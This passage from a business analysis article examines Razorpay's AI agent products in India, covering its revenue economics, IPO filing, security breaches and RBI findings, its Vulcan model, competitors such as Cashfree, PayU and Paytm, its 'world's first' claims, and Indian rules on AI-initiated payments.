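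Under the new rules, a negligent customer who loses up to ₹50,000 to fraud can receive 85% of the net loss, up to ₹25,000, but only once in their lifetime. For the ₹940 dinner this would be ₹799, so most people would do better to save the claim for a larger loss. The compensation would not cover a mistake by Claude that involved no fraud.

NPCI plans to include a liability framework in its new protocol, but Apetrei reported that sources gave no details. Until that framework is in place, buyers need to notice wrong debits quickly. The new RBI rules require a text message only for transactions above ₹500, so a ₹300 snack order may not trigger one. The bank must still send the notification that Reserve Pay requires, but it might appear only in an app. A buyer who lets Claude make small purchases is safer checking the account every few days, because a monthly statement could arrive after the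 five-day limit.

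## Razorpay's position in India's agentic commerce

Razorpay earned about 27 paise in revenue for every ₹100 it processed in the year to March 2026 (FY26). It processed ₹16.17 lakh crore (₹16.17 trillion) that year, and its revenue grew 17%, according to Business Today's *IPO bound Razorpay hits $100 billion payment milestone in nine years* (2026). Revenue the year before was ₹3,783 crore, according to Rediff's *Razorpay Reports Rs 1,209 Cr Loss* (2025), so FY26 revenue was about ₹4,400 crore.

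Agents could bring Razorpay revenue that doesn't depend on taking a cut of each payment. They also give the company a place in agentic commerce, where AI agents carry out steps of buying and selling for the buyer or the seller.

### Why a payments company sells agents

If a customer buys the ₹2,000 headphones with a credit card and the shop pays a 2% fee, most of that ₹40 goes to the bank that issued the card. The card network and the acquiring bank also take a share, and Razorpay keeps what is left.

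Ordinary UPI payments bring in even less. Since January 2020, the Indian government has banned the usual percentage fee, the merchant discount rate, on UPI payments from a bank account. It has paid a subsidy instead, but this goes to banks and UPI apps. In 2024–25, the subsidy was 0.15% on payments of up to ₹2,000 to small merchants, or at most ₹3 per payment. Razorpay can still charge for the checkout software around a UPI payment, but a merchant who knows that UPI itself is free has good reason to negotiate that charge.

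Growth in payments has also become less profitable. Rediff reported that Razorpay's revenue rose 65% in FY25, but its gross profit (revenue minus direct costs such as bank fees) rose only 41%. Gross profit fell from 39 paise per rupee of revenue in FY24 to 34 paise in FY25. If the FY25 share held in FY26, Razorpay made about ₹1.85 in gross profit on an average payment of ₹2,000.

This is a rough estimate because revenue includes other products, such as payroll software. The ₹16.17 lakh crore also covers more than shoppers' purchases, since online payments made up only about ₹10.8 lakh crore of it. Small shops usually pay more than the average rate, because large companies negotiate discounts that lower the average.

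Even so, agent fees could matter. At the average rate, Razorpay earns about ₹2,700 a month from a shop with monthly sales of ₹10 lakh. A dispute agent at the hypothetical price of ₹5,000 a month would nearly triple that, before the cost of the model and any phone calls.

The extra sales that agents produce would earn Razorpay very little. In the abandoned cart example, calling 1,000 customers brought in about 40 extra orders at ₹1,800 each, or ₹72,000 in payments. Razorpay would earn about ₹200 on those payments at its average rate, while the calls cost ₹8,000. Even a 2% fee would bring in ₹1,440 before the banks took their share. Razorpay therefore can't fund the cart agent from payment fees, and merchants will probably have to pay for it once the promotional pricing ends.

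Agents could also make merchants less likely to leave Razorpay. A shop that has connected Shopify, Tally and WhatsApp, set its discount ceilings and chosen which actions need approval would have to repeat that work if it switched to a rival. Keeping such merchants would be valuable to Razorpay even if the agents made no profit.

### The IPO filing

Slowing growth gives Razorpay another reason to look for new income. Its updated prospectus, dated 2 December 2026, shows that revenue growth fell from 65% in FY25 to 17% in FY26. In the six months to September 2026, revenue grew 9.8% to ₹2,408 crore, Business Standard reported.

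Razorpay's net loss fell 68% in FY26, to ₹391.9 crore, but that figure overstates the improvement in the business. Much of the previous year's loss came from one-time restructuring and tax costs when Razorpay moved its legal home from the United States to India, as Rediff explained. The half-year result is a better guide to the business. The loss fell 24.4%, to ₹169.9 crore, because expenses grew more slowly than revenue.

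Razorpay wants to raise up to ₹2,700 crore by issuing new shares. It plans to spend part of this between FY28 and FY30:

| Purpose | Planned spending |
|---|---:|
| Cloud infrastructure | ₹530 crore |
| Subscriptions to AI tools and other technology products | ₹440 crore |
| Staff for international and cross-border business | ₹375 crore |
| Brand building and promotion | ₹350 crore |

The ₹440 crore comes to about ₹147 crore a year, but it is a poor measure of Razorpay's commitment to Agent Studio. It could go to coding assistants for Razorpay's engineers or to models that run merchants' agents, and it also covers other technology. Press coverage of the filing does not appear to have reported how many merchants use Agent Studio, how much it earns or what Razorpay pays Anthropic. An investor would need all three figures to judge whether agents can make up for slower growth in payments.

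Razorpay also disclosed security and compliance problems, which matter to anyone giving its software more control. It lost about ₹58 crore in two breaches, according to IANS's *Razorpay suffered Rs 58 crore breach-related losses, faced RBI scrutiny* (2026). In October 2026, someone gained unauthorised access at its Malaysian subsidiary, Curlec, and diverted about ₹50.9 crore from a merchant's account. Malaysian authorities are still investigating. In May 2022, attackers changed the status of failed payments to "approved" in data passing through the browser, which cost Razorpay ₹7.44 crore, though it later recovered ₹1.24 crore.

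Neither breach is known to have involved an AI agent. But the 2022 attack shows why an agent should check a payment's status on Razorpay's servers. An agent that relied on the altered status would have treated the order as paid and might have told the shop to send the goods.

The RBI inspected Razorpay Payments, the group's payments company, in May 2026. IANS reported that the RBI found missing identity documents for some merchants and approved policies that let staff waive mandatory identity checks on merchants, including PAN verification and sanctions screening. The RBI also calculated the company's net worth as ₹190 crore, against ₹736.53 crore in its audited certificate, because the RBI treated certain preference shares and tax assets differently. Both figures are far above the RBI's ₹25 crore minimum for companies that collect payments for merchants, but the RBI considered the discrepancy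 a violation.

The findings on identity checks are relevant to Agentic Onboarding, which Razorpay says can sign up a merchant in five minutes. Software could reduce missing documents by refusing to open an account without them. But it could also quickly apply a bad waiver policy to thousands of merchants, so Razorpay would need to fix the policy first.

### From ChatGPT to WhatsApp

Since October 2025, Razorpay has worked with several AI companies and built a model of its own.

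| Date | Move | AI behind it | What is public about its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | UPI payments inside ChatGPT | OpenAI's models | A pilot |
| February 2026 | UPI payments inside Claude | Anthropic's Claude | A pilot with a small group of users |
| March 2026 | Agent Studio | Claude Agent SDK, with room for several models | Early access in spring, published terms in July |
| March 2026 | Buying by chat inside apps such as Zomato | Undisclosed | An announcement |
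| August 2026 | Vulcan | Razorpay's own model | Razorpay's own results |
| November 2026 | Payments in Meta's business agent on WhatsApp | Meta's models | An announcement |

Razorpay announced the ChatGPT pilot with NPCI and OpenAI on 9 October 2025. The online grocer BigBasket and the mobile operator Vi were among the first merchants, and Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank were the banking partners. The later Claude pilot had the same basic idea.

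In March 2026, Razorpay also introduced buying by chat within merchants' own apps. New Kerala's *Razorpay Launches AI Agent Studio to Automate Business Operations* gives Zomato as an example. One advantage for merchants is that customers stay in their app, where a general assistant can't send them to a competitor. A customer who wants to compare Zomato with Swiggy would be better off with Claude or ChatGPT. Razorpay is not known to have named the model behind the in-app chat, and the chat's launch alongside Agent Studio is not evidence that it uses Claude.

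Vulcan, which Razorpay launched on 18 August, is the company's own AI model and is not based on Claude. It uses a transformer, as language models do, but Razorpay trained it on payments instead of text. It scores the possible routes for a payment, looks for fraud across merchants, flags risky cash-on-delivery orders and suggests a payment method. Razorpay built it with technology from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business.

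Amazon published Razorpay's description of the training data as about 3 trillion data points from 4 billion payments, with roughly 3,000 signals per transaction. The totals average about 750 data points per payment, a quarter of the 3,000 signals. Razorpay may calculate extra signals from the original data, but it has not explained the difference.

Razorpay claims that payment success rates improved by 8–10% and that the model caught eight times as much international card fraud. It says the model also identified five times as many fraudulent or disputed transactions without raising more alerts, and showed 40% more shoppers their preferred UPI app. Blinkit, Bachatt and redBus are among the businesses using parts of the model.

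The first result is ambiguous. If a shop completes 75 of every 100 payments, an 8% improvement could mean 81 or 83. The fraud result would be more useful if Razorpay disclosed how many honest customers the model blocked, since a system can catch more fraud by refusing more payments. The claim about alerts covers only the third result.

In November, Razorpay's *8x More International Card Fraud Stopped* (2026) reported four results that the company called early. They were the same four it had reported in August, when it attributed them to components it had tested before the full launch. There was still no new public evidence from the nearly three months of operation in between.

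Vulcan could eventually help the merchant agents by detecting likely disputes early, which might let a shop refund the customer before the bank raises a chargeback. Vulcan already overlaps with RTO Shield. Both screen for risky cash-on-delivery orders, Vulcan before checkout and RTO Shield before dispatch. Razorpay has not explained whether the two share data or could rate the same order differently.

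Razorpay can also earn payment fees from sales that involve neither Claude nor Agent Studio, through its November integration with Meta's WhatsApp agent.

Working with ChatGPT, Claude, WhatsApp and merchants' own apps is a sensible strategy for a payments company, because Razorpay doesn't have to guess which one shoppers will choose. But a list of partners is weak evidence that people buy this way. None of the companies is known to have published the number of purchases or repeat buyers, or the share of orders that went wrong.

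Razorpay's total payment volume can't show how much people spend through AI assistants, because even a fairly popular service would add too little to notice. If 100,000 people each spent ₹10,000 this way in a year, they would add ₹100 crore, or about 0.006% of Razorpay's FY26 volume.

### Cashfree, PayU and Paytm

Among Razorpay's rivals, Cashfree has the most similar range of agent products. It launched merchant agents in August 2026, five months after Razorpay's announcement. These include a payment follow-up agent that can contact customers. In November, Cashfree added Checkout for Agents, for AI that buys on someone's behalf.

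Buying agents struggle with checkout pages designed for people, a problem the November product addresses. Razorpay's pilots avoid those pages by letting the customer pay inside the assistant, but only with merchants that have joined. Cashfree's approach could suit a small shop that wants orders from many assistants and can't negotiate with each AI company, though it would still depend on those assistants supporting the checkout.

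Cashfree's net loss was ₹118.5 crore in FY26 and its revenue grew 51%, according to PTI's *Cashfree Payments Net Loss Narrows to Rs 118.5 Cr in FY26* (2026). Its revenue growth rate was three times Razorpay's, though Cashfree is smaller. Agents had almost no effect on these figures because the financial year ended on 31 March, less than three weeks after Razorpay announced Agent Studio and months before Cashfree launched its agents.

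PayU, another large payments company in India, followed with Agent HQ in September 2026. Merchants comparing it with Agent Studio should ask PayU which actions need approval and which agents they can turn on now, since "agent" can mean either a tool that drafts a refund or one that sends it.

Paytm's connector for Claude is more limited because it only retrieves information. A merchant could use it to look up payments but would have to make a refund elsewhere. This makes it less useful than an agent that can also make the refund, but much safer, because if Claude misunderstands a question about yesterday's sales, the merchant gets a wrong answer but no money leaves the account.

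Razorpay goes further by offering its dashboard inside both Claude and ChatGPT, where it says merchants can "manage payments, resolve disputes, and track performance". In its July terms for Agent Studio, Razorpay defines agents as software "capable of autonomously executing queries and tasks". Its seven merchant agents cover a broad range of tasks, from parcel returns to cash forecasts.

Breadth and power to act don't show that an agent works well, and no known independent test compares these companies' agents on the same merchants. A shop that already uses Cashfree or PayU therefore has little reason to move its payments to Razorpay for the agents alone. Switching would also mean setting up its checkout again and moving its subscribers' mandates.

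### The "world's first" claim

Abrar reported the narrowest of Razorpay's several versions of this claim, that it launched the first Agent Studio built on the Claude Agent SDK. This version is almost certainly true, but it excludes products built with other companies' tools.

The broadest version of the claim, that Razorpay's was the first platform where AI agents work alongside businesses, is false. The American software company Salesforce opened AgentExchange, a marketplace for business agents, in March 2025, a year before Razorpay's launch. Razorpay should have known about AgentExchange, since Salesforce's venture capital arm is a Razorpay shareholder.

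Mathur's version of the claim, that Agent Studio is the first agent platform built on top of payments, is more plausible. Stripe released a toolkit in November 2024 that let developers' agents create payment links, and its Smart Disputes product also came before Agent Studio. But these were a toolkit for programmers and a single automated service, while Agent Studio combines a marketplace of ready-made agents with a tool for building agents in plain English. Razorpay may have been first if "platform" means that combination, but Stripe was earlier if it means any payments system on which a business can run agents.

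Razorpay has a better case for being first among the Indian rivals compared here. It announced Agent Studio five months before Cashfree's merchant agents and six months before PayU's Agent HQ. However, access was still limited at the time, so its lead in ordinary commercial use may have been shorter.

### Whether Claude gives Razorpay a lasting advantage

Building on Claude probably helped Razorpay launch quickly, because its engineers could concentrate on payments. But Anthropic offers the same SDK to other developers, including Razorpay's competitors, and Paytm already has a connector for Claude. Razorpay and Anthropic have no publicly known exclusive agreement in India.

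Razorpay seems to be keeping its choice of models open. Its terms allow models from several providers, its dashboard works in ChatGPT as well as Claude, and Mathur has discussed letting merchants choose a cheaper model. This flexibility is good for merchants because Razorpay can switch if another company releases a better model, although it should test each agent again first.

Any lasting advantage is more likely to come from what Razorpay has added. It handles payments for many merchants and can record which retries succeeded and which evidence won disputes. If it uses those results to improve its agents, a rival with fewer payments would struggle to catch up. A large network would also let it run randomised tests that a small competitor could not.

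This argument has two weaknesses. Cashfree, PayU and Paytm also process payments, so they have data similar to Razorpay's, though less of it. And much of what the agents need comes from Shopify, couriers and accounting programs, which rivals can connect to as well. Razorpay could use its scale to build better agents, but it hasn't yet published results showing that it has.

Merchants may stay with Razorpay more because of the effort of switching than because of the quality of its agents. A merchant that keeps its own copies of discount rules, contact consents and dispute evidence would be less dependent on Razorpay, because it could set up a rival's agent without starting from scratch.

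### What India permits in December 2026

The RBI regulates how customers in India approve payments, but there is no general ban on AI shopping or general licence for AI to spend a customer's money. Since 1 April 2026, most domestic digital payments have needed at least two separate proofs of the customer's identity, such as a registered phone and a PIN, with no known exemption for AI agents. How freely an agent can pay therefore depends on how far in advance the customer can give approval.

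| Way to pay | When the customer approves | Use by AI beyond pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Payment link or ordinary checkout | At each payment | Possible, because the customer still authorises the payment |
| Subscription mandate | At registration, and again for most payments above ₹15,000 | Possible for agreed renewals, but not for new purchases |
| UPI Reserve Pay | When reserving money for one merchant | The feature exists, but the ChatGPT and Claude services began as pilots |
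| UPI Circle for software | When linking the software to the account | Only with software that NPCI approves |
| Unified Agentic Protocol | In advance, for small payments | On hold |

An assistant can already compare headphones, fill a cart and open the payment page without a new policy. The customer then enters a PIN. This is slower than letting Claude finish the order, but it lets the customer catch mistakes, such as a second pair added by accident.

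Wider use of payments that do not require a PIN each time depends mainly on the Unified Agentic Protocol, whose launch NPCI postponed in September. As of early December, NPCI is not known to have set a new launch date. In August 2025, an RBI committee recommended principles for the use of AI in finance, but these do not authorise any new kind of payment.

Razorpay's merchant agents can carry on despite the delay, because none of their jobs requires an AI to make a new purchase without the customer's PIN. They send payment links, work with existing mandates, answer disputes or report on cash. Razorpay's services for buyers have much more to gain from the protocol, since they could then handle small orders across many shops.

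A common standard could also weaken Razorpay's early lead. Its pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic give it experience that other payment companies may lack. If NPCI opens the protocol to all payment companies on equal terms, Cashfree, PayU and Paytm could offer the same basic way to pay, and merchants could choose a provider based on fees, reliability and help when an order goes wrong.
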